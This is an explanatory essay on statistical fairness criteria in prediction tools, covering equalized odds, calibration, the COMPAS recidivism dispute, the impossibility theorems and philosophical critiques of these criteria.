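# Equalized odds, calibration and injustice: philosophical critiques of statistical fairness criteria and the causal and structural alternatives

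## What equalized odds and calibration require, and why they conflict

The field of algorithmic fairness, which spans computer science, law and philosophy, studies when it is fair to use a computed prediction about a person to decide how to treat them. Courts use such predictions to set bail, banks to lend, employers to hire, police forces to plan patrols, and hospitals to choose patients for extra care. Much of the field's work since 2016 concerns statistical criteria of fairness, which compare a tool's predictions with what later happened in each social group and require some rate to be the same in every group. The two best known are equalized odds and calibration within groups. Roughly, equalized odds requires that the tool make each kind of mistake equally often in each group, and calibration requires that the predicted outcome be equally common among people with the same score, whichever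 group they belong to. When the groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, only a perfect tool can meet both requirements.

Some philosophers defend one criterion against the other. Others think that comparing predictions with outcomes is the wrong way to assess fairness, because it leaves out how the groups came to differ and how decisions affect people. Their alternatives include definitions of fairness based on causal models, which specify which facts about a person influence which others. They also include a duty not to make the victims of an earlier wrong worse off again, and theories of structural injustice, which address disadvantage that many actors and institutions produce together, often without any single wrongdoer.

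### From records to classifications

The makers of a predictive tool start with records of past cases. Each record contains some facts about a person, such as age, prior arrests or income, and an outcome label, which is the recorded fact the makers want to predict, such as a new arrest within two years or a loan default. A learning procedure adjusts a rule until it predicts the labels from the other facts with as little error as possible. The makers then apply the rule to new people, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

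The label can differ from the outcome people care about. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that courts are interested in new crimes, but the data record only new arrests. In the FBI figures she cites, police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. So some people recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend, and if police catch members of one group more readily than members of another, any fairness test that uses the label may be misleading.

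A positive is a person who has the outcome being predicted, whether or not that outcome is good, and everyone else is a negative. For a bail tool, a positive is someone the police arrest again. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the outcome.

Many tools give a risk score, an estimated probability that the person is positive. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the tool classes a person as positive. A lower threshold catches more of the actual positives but also produces more false alarms. Once the outcomes are known, every person falls into one of four cells.

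| | Classed as negative | Classed as positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actually negative | true negative (TN) | false positive (FP) |
| Actually positive | false negative (FN) | true positive (TP) |

The dispute over fairness turns on three rates:

- The false positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN), is the share of actual negatives whom the tool wrongly classes as positive.
- The false negative rate, FNR = FN / (FN + TP), is the share of actual positives whom the tool wrongly classes as negative.
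- The positive predictive value, PPV = TP / (TP + FP), is the share of people classed as positive who really are positive.

The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who are actually negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* divides instead by the number of people the tool classed as positive, which gives 1 − PPV and can rank two groups in the opposite order.

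### Equalized odds, calibration and predictive parity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalized odds. Write Y for the actual outcome (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative), Ŷ for the tool's classification, and A for the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. A tool meets equalized odds if Ŷ and A are independent given Y. With a yes-or-no outcome and two groups, a and b, that comes to:

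Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

Pr(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

The first line requires equal false positive rates across groups, and the second requires equal false negative rates. Hardt and colleagues preferred equalized odds to an older criterion, demographic parity, under which the predictor must classify the same share of each group as positive. A perfectly accurate predictor always satisfies equalized odds, because it makes no errors, but it violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ. They also showed how to achieve equalized odds from an existing score without training a new model, by setting a different threshold for each group, randomizing where necessary, and accepting the loss of accuracy.

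Calibration within groups concerns the score, S. For every score r and every group a it requires:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = r, A = a) = r

Calibration requires that if a tool gives a score of 0.7 to a hundred black defendants and a hundred white defendants, about seventy of each hundred turn out positive. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, defend this requirement on practical grounds. If the same score went with different frequencies in two groups, a decision maker would have a clear incentive to treat people with that score differently according to their group. A weaker version requires only that the frequency be the same in each group, not that it match the score, so a score of 7 out of 10 may go with a 60% arrest rate if it does so in every group. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, prefers the weaker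 version, partly because it also applies to scores that are not probabilities.

Predictive parity is the counterpart of calibration for yes-or-no classifications. It requires equal positive predictive values:

Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

A calibrated score can still violate predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive values across groups. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and everyone who clears it scores 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. If the score is calibrated in both groups, the positive predictive values are 90% and 60%.

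Equalized odds compares predictions across groups among people with the same outcome, while calibration and predictive parity compare outcomes across groups among people with the same prediction. In 2016, this difference became the subject of a public dispute.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a tool from the company Northpointe that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. It uses up to 137 facts from a questionnaire and criminal records, excluding race. It gives a score from 1 to 10, which Northpointe labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). In *Machine Bias*, a May 2016 investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants.

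A companion article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, sets out the method. The reporters obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, mainly to decide whether to release them before trial. They matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missed court hearings. Medium and high scores both counted as a positive classification. The results for black and white defendants were these:

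| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS had classed 805 of the 1,795 black defendants without a new arrest as positive, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants without one. Among these defendants, Chouldechova found that the odds of a positive classification were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. The odds were still 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

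Northpointe replied that, as the last row of the table shows, a positive classification was right about equally often for both races, so a judge could read it the same way for both. The company called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores have different distributions. ProPublica quoted those words in a rejoinder that stood by its findings, but it misstated the denominator, describing the 45% and 23% as shares of the *higher-risk* defendants. By ProPublica's own counts, 37% of higher-risk black defendants and 41% of higher-risk white defendants had no new arrest, so the result on that measure is slightly worse for white defendants.

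Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers who said they were not advocating for COMPAS, published a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They took 5,278 of the same defendants and applied the usual test for bias in educational and psychological testing, which in effect checks the weaker version of calibration. In the low category 29% of white and 35% of black defendants had a new arrest, in the medium category 53% and 56%, and in the high category 73% and 75%. Once a statistical model contained the score, age and sex, adding race did not significantly improve its predictions. They concluded that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of a new arrest for either race, which is a fair summary, though the six-point gap in the low category is not negligible.

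They also criticized ProPublica's procedure. They argued that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scale for people on probation and parole, not for defendants awaiting trial, and they objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. The grouping matters less than it may seem, because the false positive rates still differed when Flores and colleagues counted only high scores as positive. The rates fell to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger ratio. Chouldechova also found unequal error rates across the range of thresholds.

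According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error inflated the two-year recidivism rate in ProPublica's data to 45.1%, and correcting the cut-off date lowers it to 36.2%. The base rates and positive predictive values in the table are therefore probably too high. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among people who did, so neither depends on the relative size of the two groups.

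### Why no imperfect tool can satisfy both

The two sides mostly agreed on the counts but disagreed about which ones mattered. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ this much, a tool with equal positive predictive values must have unequal error rates.

The argument is arithmetic. Call a group's base rate p. Among the people whom the tool classes as positive, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. The true positives make up a share 1 − FNR of the actual positives. And for every actual negative in the group there are p/(1 − p) actual positives. Multiplying the three gives the number of false positives per actual negative, which is the false positive rate:

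FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both. The first group has 500 actual positives, and the tool correctly flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it must flag 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. The group has 500 actual negatives, so its false positive rate is 200/500, or 40%. In the second group, the tool correctly flags 180 of the 300 actual positives and flags 300 people in total, 120 of them wrongly. But this group has 700 actual negatives, so its false positive rate is 120/700, or about 17%.

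If a positive classification adds a year in jail, people in the first group who would not have reoffended spend on average about twelve weeks longer in jail than their counterparts in the second group. Chouldechova proved more generally that, under a rule with one lighter and one heavier penalty, the gap in average penalty between the two groups' non-reoffenders equals the difference in penalties times the difference in false positive rates.

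The makers of a tool can choose which of the three rates differs between the groups. They can equalize the false positive rates while keeping the positive predictive values equal, but then the false negative rates will differ. In the example, that would mean missing 74% of the first group's actual positives instead of 40%. Chouldechova calculated that for COMPAS it would mean raising the false negative rate for black defendants to around 70%. They can instead equalize the false negative rates and let the false positive rates differ. Or they can give up predictive parity, for instance by setting different thresholds for the two groups, which Chouldechova thinks may be the best course in at least some cases. When base rates differ, the formula allows all three rates to be equal only if the tool makes no false positives.

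In a related theorem, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can satisfy three conditions at once only if the available facts allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is calibration within groups. The other two are balance conditions: one requires actual negatives to have the same average score in both groups, and the other requires the same of actual positives. The balance conditions extend the idea of equal false positive and false negative rates from classifications to scores, and any score that meets equalized odds also meets them.

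The core of the proof is short. Suppose a score satisfies all three conditions. Let x be the average score of actual negatives and y the average score of actual positives; by the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate p, because a share r of the people at each score r are positive, and adding up over all the scores gives the total number of positives. So in each group:

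(1 − p)x + py = p

With a base rate of 50%, this reduces to x = 1 − y, and with 30%, to x = (3/7)(1 − y). Both equations can hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, so every negative scores 0 and every positive scores 1. If the base rates are equal, both groups give the same equation and there is no contradiction.

Neither exception is much use to a court. Few tools come near perfect prediction, and equal base rates only make it possible to satisfy the three conditions together. The simple case that Kleinberg and colleagues give is a score that is the same for everybody, which would not help a judge decide whom to release. Even coming close to meeting all three conditions requires something close to perfect prediction or equal base rates. Requiring only the weaker version of calibration alongside equalized odds does not avoid the conflict, because replacing each score with the actual frequency of positives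 among the people who receive it makes a weakly calibrated score fully calibrated and preserves equalized odds. The same constraint applies to a judge who estimates risks unaided, since none of this depends on machine learning.

### Requirement, guarantee or evidence

The theorem's implications for fair prediction depend on whether the criteria are *necessary conditions* of fairness, meaning that a prediction can't be fair without meeting them. ProPublica relied on such a condition when it inferred bias from unequal false positive rates, since the inference works only if fairness requires equal ones. If equalized odds and calibration are both necessary, nobody can predict fairly where base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Some writers have accepted that conclusion. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, instead examines eleven proposed criteria and argues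 that none of them, except perhaps calibration, is necessary.

Engineers often train a model to be as accurate as possible while meeting a criterion such as equalized odds. Fleisher observes that this practice treats the criterion as a *sufficient condition* for fairness. (People who speak of "definitions" of fairness treat the criteria as both necessary and sufficient.) The theorem doesn't rule out sufficient conditions, because a tool would need to meet only one of them to be fair. But the criteria are too easy to meet to guarantee fairness. Hardt and colleagues note that a constant prediction satisfies equalized odds. If a court classed every defendant as positive and jailed them all, its false positive rate would be 100% and its false negative rate 0% in every group, but that would hardly prove the policy fair. Hardt and colleagues also call their criterion "oblivious" because it depends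 only on the joint statistics of prediction, outcome and protected attribute. They proved that two situations can have the same joint statistics but differ in how the variables depend on one another, and so perhaps in how fair they seem.

The third possibility is that violating a criterion is *evidence* of unfairness, as a fever is evidence of infection. Hedden allows that violations of the criteria he rejects as requirements may still be evidence of this kind. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) takes a similar view of the ratio of false positives to false negatives. She argues that a difference between groups in this ratio gives important reasons to suspect unfairness, though it does not itself make a tool unfair. Fleisher extends the idea to statistical criteria in general. On this view, COMPAS can pass one test and fail another without paradox, since evidence often conflicts.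 But how strongly a failed test suggests unfairness depends on background knowledge that the test does not supply. In Broward County, that would include how the police decide whom to arrest, and why 51% of one group and 39% of the other had a new arrest on record.

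## Whether unequal error rates show that a prediction is unfair

The case for equalized odds starts from the idea that people who behave alike should face the same risk of error, whichever group they belong to. For example, a court should be no more likely to jail a black defendant by mistake than a white defendant if neither would commit another crime. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the criterion, called the half that concerns false negatives "equal opportunity". In lending, it requires that applicants who would repay a loan get one at the same rate in each group.

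In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) defend a more general principle, that a decision rule is unfair when people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects. If future reoffending is the feature that justifies detention, this principle comes very close to equalized odds.

A court setting bail does not know who will reoffend, so it can treat people alike only when it has similar evidence about them. Those who will not reoffend may, on the evidence, look more dangerous in one group than in another. The philosophical dispute is largely about whether that difference makes the court's predictions unfair.

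### People, coins and rooms

Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for a plainly fair prediction method and checks which criteria it violates. In his example, each person is randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The method uses that number as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method can be expected to predict the flips as well, and this one ignores which room a person is in.

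Room A holds 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125. Room B holds 10 people with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their numbers imply. In room A, 9 of the 12 coins marked 0.75 and 1 of the 8 marked 0.125 land heads. In room B, 6 of the 10 marked 0.6 and 4 of the 10 marked 0.4 do. Each room therefore has 10 heads and 10 tails. In room A, the method wrongly predicts heads for 3 of the 10 coins that land tails, and tails for 1 of the 10 that land heads. In room B, it makes 4 mistakes of each kind.

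| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of actual positives | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of actual negatives | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The method violates equalized odds, predictive parity and both balance conditions. It satisfies only one of the eleven criteria on Hedden's list, calibration, which he tentatively defends.

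If the method is fair, equal error rates are not necessary for fair prediction. Hedden goes further and thinks the method is *perfectly* fair, so its unequal error rates are not even partly unfair in a way that some other consideration outweighs. The error rates here differ even though the base rates are equal. This matters because the impossibility theorems encourage the idea that unequal base rates cause the problem.

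Equalizing the error rates in this example would help nobody. The numbers in room B contain too little information for any method to lower its error rates to room A's. If all mistakes count equally, the way to equalize the rates that adds the fewest mistakes is to raise both of room A's rates to 40%. One could do this by ignoring a person's coin two times in three and, in those cases, predicting heads with a probability of 45%. On average, this adds four mistakes in room A and changes nothing in room B.

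Hedden asks only whether a prediction is unfair to individuals *because of their group membership*, and he allows that people may put a fair prediction to unfair use. He also grants that his rooms are very unlike races. Society did not construct them, nobody has oppressed people for being in room B, and being there does not affect a person's coin. Real groups with equal base rates probably resemble each other more than his rooms do. He answers that a single case, however artificial, is enough to refute a claim that a criterion is necessary for fairness. To the objection that a prediction nobody acts on cannot be unfair to anyone, he replies that one could add prizes and penalties without creating any unfairness between the rooms.

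He also offers a version without coins, in which a well-calibrated tool predicts loan defaults for people whose incomes and debts resulted from all sorts of injustice. These people are assigned to the two rooms at random. The error rates may well differ between the rooms, but the tool is not unfair to anyone for being in room B.

This answers the complaint that the example depends on coins. But chance still decides who is in which room, so a person's room explains nothing about their score, whereas race helps to explain many of the facts that a bail tool uses. Someone could accept everything Hedden proves and still hold that error rates must be equal between groups whose membership shapes people's lives. They would then need to explain why a group's social significance makes a difference.

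### Clear cases and marginal cases

The error rates are higher in room B because its people are harder to predict. Their coins are all close to 0.5, while most of those in room A are not. Statisticians call this problem *infra-marginality*. Marginal cases are people whose risk is close to the threshold, and infra-marginal cases are people whose risk is well away from it. An error rate averages over both, so it depends on how many infra-marginal cases a group contains as well as on how the tool treats the marginal ones.

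Hedden traces the point to Ian Ayres's 2002 work and credits Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel with bringing it into the debate about algorithms. In their view, fairness requires the same treatment at the margin, so the least suspicious black person a tool classes as a likely offender should be exactly as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it classes that way.

The error rates in room B can change even if the method treats the original occupants exactly as before. Suppose 20 people with coins marked 0.05 join the room, and 1 gets heads and 19 get tails. The method predicts tails for all of them. The false positive rate drops from 4 in 10 (40%) to 4 in 29 (14%), and the false negative rate rises from 4 in 10 (40%) to 5 in 11 (45%). In the same way, a police force could lower a bail tool's false positive rate for black defendants by arresting more black people who are obviously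 harmless.

Similar error rates can also hide a double standard. If the threshold is lowered to 0.3 in the enlarged room B but kept at 0.5 in room A, someone with a 0.4 coin counts as positive in room B but would count as negative in room A. Yet the false positive rates are 34% and 30%, and the false negative rates are 9% and 10%, so an auditor who checked only those figures would find almost nothing wrong.

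Comparing people at the margin is also difficult because real people's risk can't be observed directly. Which defendants count as marginal depends on which facts the tool uses and how it weighs them, and Hedden acknowledges that both choices are usually controversial.

### Filbert's complaint

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, asks what complaint a person could reasonably make if their group has the higher false positive rate. In his main example, a lecturer grades papers that each deserve either an A or a B. Section 1 of the class has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. The lecturer gives 10 Bs in Section 1, of which 2 are mistaken, and 20 Bs in Section 2, of which 4 are mistaken. A B is therefore correct 80% of the time in both sections, but 10% of the papers that deserve an A receive a B in Section 1, compared with 40% in Section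 2.

Filbert, a student who wrongly got a B, says that being in Section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long thinks that Filbert can complain about the mistake but has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because a B was just as likely to be wrong there. He argues more generally that if a disparity gives the members of a group no reason to prefer belonging to another group, it gives them no complaint of procedural unfairness. He adds that a disparity that gives nobody such a complaint is not enough to make a procedure unfair.

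The numbers do not quite support the verdict on Filbert. In Section 1, 18 of the 20 A grades are correct, but in Section 2 only 6 of 10 are. A fifth of the B papers get an A in both sections, so students who wrote a B paper fare equally well in either, while students who wrote an A paper fare worse in Section 2. That looks like a reason to prefer Section 1.

The example works with different numbers. Suppose each section has 45 papers, and the lecturer grades by how a paper looks. 80% of the weak-looking papers deserve a B, and 80% of the strong-looking ones deserve an A. Section 1 has 10 weak-looking papers and Section 2 has 35. Both grades are now right 80% of the time in both sections, but 2 of the 30 papers that deserve an A in Section 1 get a B (7%), compared with 7 of the 15 in Section 2 (47%). Filbert's paper would look weak in either section, so moving him would not change his grade,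 and Long's verdict seems correct.

The repaired example works because a student's section does not affect how the paper looks. Suppose instead that students in Section 2 had learned to write in a style that this lecturer tends to misread. Filbert might then have good reason to wish he had been in Section 1. Likewise, a black defendant whom the police have arrested often because they patrol his neighbourhood heavily may have reason to think his score would have been lower if he were white. Long could reply that this complaint is about the patrols, not the false positive rate. That seems right, but in such cases the unequal rate may still accompany a real grievance.

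In Long's own account, fairness depends on giving people's interests their proper weight when setting the threshold. On the simplest model, which he offers as one option among several, a decision maker assigns a value V to each of the four possible results and maximizes expected value. A positive decision is then better whenever the person's risk is above

t = [V(TN) − V(FP)] / [V(TN) − V(FP) + V(TP) − V(FN)]

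If correct decisions have a value of 0 and both kinds of mistake have a value of −1, the threshold is 50%. If wrongful detention is twice as bad as wrongful release, the threshold rises to 67%. Groups can therefore warrant different thresholds when mistakes harm them differently, and Long thinks pretrial detention may well be worse for black defendants and their communities. But the formula does not include base rates. Equalizing false positive rates would typically require a higher threshold for the group with the higher base rate, regardless of how much harm the mistakes do.

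He imagines officials using COMPAS scores to give cash to people at high risk of arrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for black people, so some of them would get nothing while white people with the same risk were paid.

Long suspects that equal false positive rates seem fair because people confuse prediction with a lottery. Suppose that 150 people are known to be short enough for a caving trip that has 120 places. Each of them, man or woman, should have the same 20% chance of missing out. A court, however, does not know which defendants are harmless, so it cannot share out the mistakes among them.

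Long does accept that false positive rates can matter indirectly. Jailing a large share of the harmless people in a community may do damage that grows with the share, and outsiders may draw ugly generalizations from it. Each mistake then does more harm, which is a reason to raise the threshold. This could matter a good deal in Broward County, where COMPAS classed 45% of the black defendants without a new arrest as positive.

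### Predictions from other people's data

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that Hedden's coin example is fair but deny that it shows much about machine learning. The number on a coin describes that coin alone, whereas a bail tool estimates a defendant's risk from what other, similar people did. They compare setting a car insurance premium with a model trained only on the customer's own driving and setting it with a model trained on many drivers, some of the same age and sex as the customer. Judging the customer by other people's accidents conflicts with the principle, accepted by many philosophers, that we should treat people as individuals.

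They take such a practice to be *pro tanto* wrong, meaning wrong unless something outweighs it. Preventing serious harm might outweigh it, but perhaps only if the harm of misclassification is distributed fairly among groups, and a fair distribution might be one that satisfies equalized odds. So equal error rates may be necessary for predictions based on other people's data, even though they are not necessary for predictions about coins.

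The conclusion is cautious, and the last steps of the argument give it little support. Viganò and colleagues suppose the requirement of proportion "for the sake of the argument" and add "whatever that means exactly". If the objection is to judging people by others' conduct, we still need a reason why making mistakes equally common in two groups would answer it. Some philosophers also reject the principle. Frederick Schauer, for instance, argues that individualized evidence relies on generalizations too. Viganò and colleagues reply that generalizing from a person's own past still differs from generalizing from other people's.

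Fleisher tries to close the gap by changing the example. In the new version, a factory makes coins in batches, coins in the same batch share the same bias, and the number on each coin now comes from earlier tosses of other coins in its batch. The error rates are as unequal as before. This reply is not fully convincing, because Viganò and colleagues say explicitly that the distinction matters morally for people but not for coins.

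Hedden's version without coins does better. A tool trained on thousands of borrowers judges everybody by other people's conduct. If that is wrong, it wrongs the people in both rooms in the same way, and the unequal error rates between the randomly filled rooms don't make it worse. Anyone who wanted to keep equalized odds as a requirement would have to restrict it to groups such as races and sexes, and their argument would then no longer depend on the source of the data.

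### When the evidence misrepresents one group

In 2023, David Gray Grant proposed a better defence of equalized odds, which changes what counts as an error. ProPublica treated a defendant as wrongly classified if he had a high score and no later arrest. For Grant, whether a classification is wrong depends on whether the person really qualified for release when the court decided. On his view, equally qualified people should have the same chance of a correct classification, whichever group they belong to. Fleisher compares this defence with luck egalitarianism, a family of theories on which people should not be worse off than others through bad luck.

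Sometimes the qualification is a disposition, such as a low enough risk of reoffending. A dangerous person who happens not to reoffend is then not a false positive. In the coin example, anyone whose coin has a chance of heads above 0.5 counts as positive, however it lands. The method classifies everyone correctly, so both error rates are zero in both rooms and equalized odds holds. Hedden's example is therefore not an objection to the revised criterion.

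The revision also covers a grievance that the coin example leaves out. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who are in fact low-risk, and a tool classes people with unstable housing as high-risk. Because one group is poorer, 40 of its low-risk members have unstable housing, compared with 10 in the other. The poorer group's low-risk members are therefore four times as likely to be misclassified, because of a disadvantage that does not reflect their conduct. Grant calls this *evidentiary unfairness*. He thinks it falls mainly on marginalized groups, because marginalization tends to produce evidence that people are unqualified even when they are qualified.

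The tool could have this problem and still satisfy predictive parity. If it also correctly flagged 60 high-risk people in the poorer group and 15 in the other, 60% of its positive classifications would be correct in each group.

The drawback of Grant's proposal is that nobody can check it against arrest records. A record shows whether the police arrested someone, and two people with the same disposition may have different records. ProPublica's figures therefore cannot establish whether COMPAS violates the revised criterion. Grant accepts that a decision maker may be unfair without being able to tell.

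Some will find that hard to believe of a court that honestly uses the best evidence it has, and will say the unfairness lies in the conditions that made the evidence misleading. But the low-risk defendants with unstable housing do have a complaint that the people in room B lack. Grant gives a good reason to care about differences in error rates between certain groups, but little support for how auditors usually measure them.

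### Giving errors the same weight

Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, looks at the balance between false positives and false negatives. She argues that a score's accuracy bears on what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to act. Even when a test is less accurate for one group, she wants to know in which direction it errs, because an exam that measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's might give men higher or lower marks than they deserve.

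The right balance between the two kinds of error depends on how bad each one is. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a terrorist, whereas criminal courts follow William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Hellman argues that one can state such a rule either as a required level of confidence or as a ratio between the two kinds of error. If juries needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but could convict black defendants on the balance of probabilities, they would clearly be discriminating by race. She thinks the same is true if the rule sets a different ratio of errors for each race. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the false positive rate is 1.6 times the false negative rate for black defendants and half the false negative rate for white defendants.

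Two groups can face the same rule under one way of stating it but different rules under the other. In the coin example, the required level of confidence is 0.5 in both rooms, but the ratio of the error rates is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Hellman herself calls the appearance of a double standard in COMPAS misleading. If the police arrested the first hundred people they met on the street, we would hope that far more than ten went free for every wrongful conviction. Because the ratio depends on who is in the pool, she treats a disparity only as a reason for suspicion, for instance of biased data. She would prefer to make the tool more accurate, even if it has to use race to decide which other facts to rely on. She suggests that unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among black ones.

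Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, hold that fairness depends on how much the decision maker cares about people from one group relative to people from another, rather than on the outcomes for each group. A decision maker's attitudes to error affect where they set a threshold. On their view, a judge who would risk jailing a harmless black defendant more readily than a harmless white one, to prevent the same crime, cares less about black defendants, who would have reason to resent this.

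The coin method is fair in both rooms by this standard, because it uses one threshold for everybody. Equal care explains what is wrong with a double standard better than the ratio of errors does. It does less to protect the low-risk defendants with unstable housing. A judge may care about them as much as about anyone and still jail them more often, because the evidence is misleading.

### Unequal error rates as evidence

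Fleisher treats all the statistical criteria as evidence of fairness or unfairness. He defends this account against a rival he calls contextualism, the view that equal error rates are necessary for fairness in some settings but not in others. In an example he takes from Loi and colleagues, a school uses a tool to predict which pupils will drop out unless they receive cash, and gives cash to those pupils. Here it seems that false positive rates should be the same for black and white pupils.

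But suppose the school deliberately directs more of the money to black pupils, to make up for past wrongs. The false positive rates will differ, yet Fleisher still thinks the programme is fair. His verdict assumes that affirmative action can be fair, which he admits is controversial. A contextualist could also say that the school's aim makes this a different context. Fleisher answers that distinguishing contexts so finely would look like an ad hoc way to save the theory.

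Fleisher recommends using what we know about a case to work out what results a fair tool would produce. If the actual results differ, that is evidence of unfairness, though further facts may outweigh it or explain it away. In an example by Clinton Castro, a city offers free anger management counselling to defendants at high risk of violence. More men than women are violent, so men have a higher false positive rate. This disparity matters little once we know that defendants wrongly classified as high risk just get free counselling. In pretrial detention, such defendants may go to jail, and Fleisher judges that COMPAS's unequal false positive rates outweigh the evidence of fairness from its calibration.

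How strongly the disparity supports a hypothesis depends on the hypothesis, because a result is strong evidence only if it would be much less likely were the hypothesis false. With base rates of 51% and 39%, almost any well-calibrated tool of ordinary accuracy would have unequal false positive rates, whether or not anything was wrong with it. So we learn little about COMPAS from the disparity that we could not have inferred from the base rates.

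Unequal error rates are more informative about the criminal justice system as a whole than about the prediction. Fleisher attributes the difference in base rates to unjust conditions, such as unequal economic opportunities and bias in arrests, and says that a just society would not produce it. Hedden would reply that background injustice does not make the prediction itself unfair. Fleisher thinks it is a mistake to separate the two, because whether a tool is unfair depends on the social system in which people use it. They disagree more about what "unfair" should cover than about what happened in Broward County.

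If unequal error rates are only evidence of unfairness, equalizing them does not necessarily make a prediction fairer. The makers of COMPAS could equalize the false positive rates by giving every white defendant a higher score. More harmless white defendants would then go to jail, and black defendants would be no better off. Fleisher calls this "news management" because it removes the evidence of unfairness without removing the unfairness.

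## Whether calibrated scores treat people fairly

Calibration was the only criterion on Hedden's list that his coin method satisfied. This alone is weak support for requiring calibration, because a method that reads each person's true chance off a coin is almost certain to be calibrated. The usual argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it.

### The same score, the same risk

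Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that an uncalibrated score is evidence for different probabilities of the predicted outcome depending on a person's group, and he thinks this looks like treating people differently because of their group membership. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson also values calibration because a given score then stands for the same average risk in every group.

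Long compares miscalibration to a double standard. Suppose a court detains everyone who scores above 0.5, and the scores are accurate for white defendants but 0.2 too high for black defendants. The court will then detain a black defendant whose real risk is 35% and release a white defendant whose real risk is 45%, and the judge may not know it.

Hedden suspects that fairness requires only the weaker version of calibration, and he regards the further demand that the frequency match the score as a condition of accuracy. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, is less sure that accuracy and fairness are separate here. If only half of the people with a score of 0.8 reoffend, and this is true of every race, then nobody has done worse because of their race. But the tool has rated all of them too harshly, and that may be unfair too.

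Calibration can also require a tool to use the protected attribute. In a variation on the coin example, the coins have no labels, but we know that each person's coin has a 10% chance of heads in room A and a 30% chance in room B. The tool can give calibrated scores only by using the room each person is in. If fairness cannot require both calibration and blindness to group membership, Hedden would drop the blindness requirement.

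### Scoring by neighbourhood

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that wants to refuse loans to minority applicants. The bank bases its risk scores on neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. This resembles *redlining*, which is now illegal in the United States.

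A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 10% of applicants with a steady income default, compared with 50% of those without one. In the north of a city, 90% of applicants have a steady income, so 14% of northerners default. In the south, 50% have one, so 30% default. The bank gives every northerner a score of 0.14 and every southerner a score of 0.30, and it lends to anyone who scores below 0.2. Within each area, the same share of minority and majority applicants have a steady income, so the scores are calibrated for both groups. But if the minority makes up 800 of the 1,000 southern applicants and 200 of the 1,000 northern ones, the bank refuses 69% of minority applicants with a steady income and 12% of majority applicants with a steady income. It also lends to 100 northerners without a steady income, who have a 50% risk of default.

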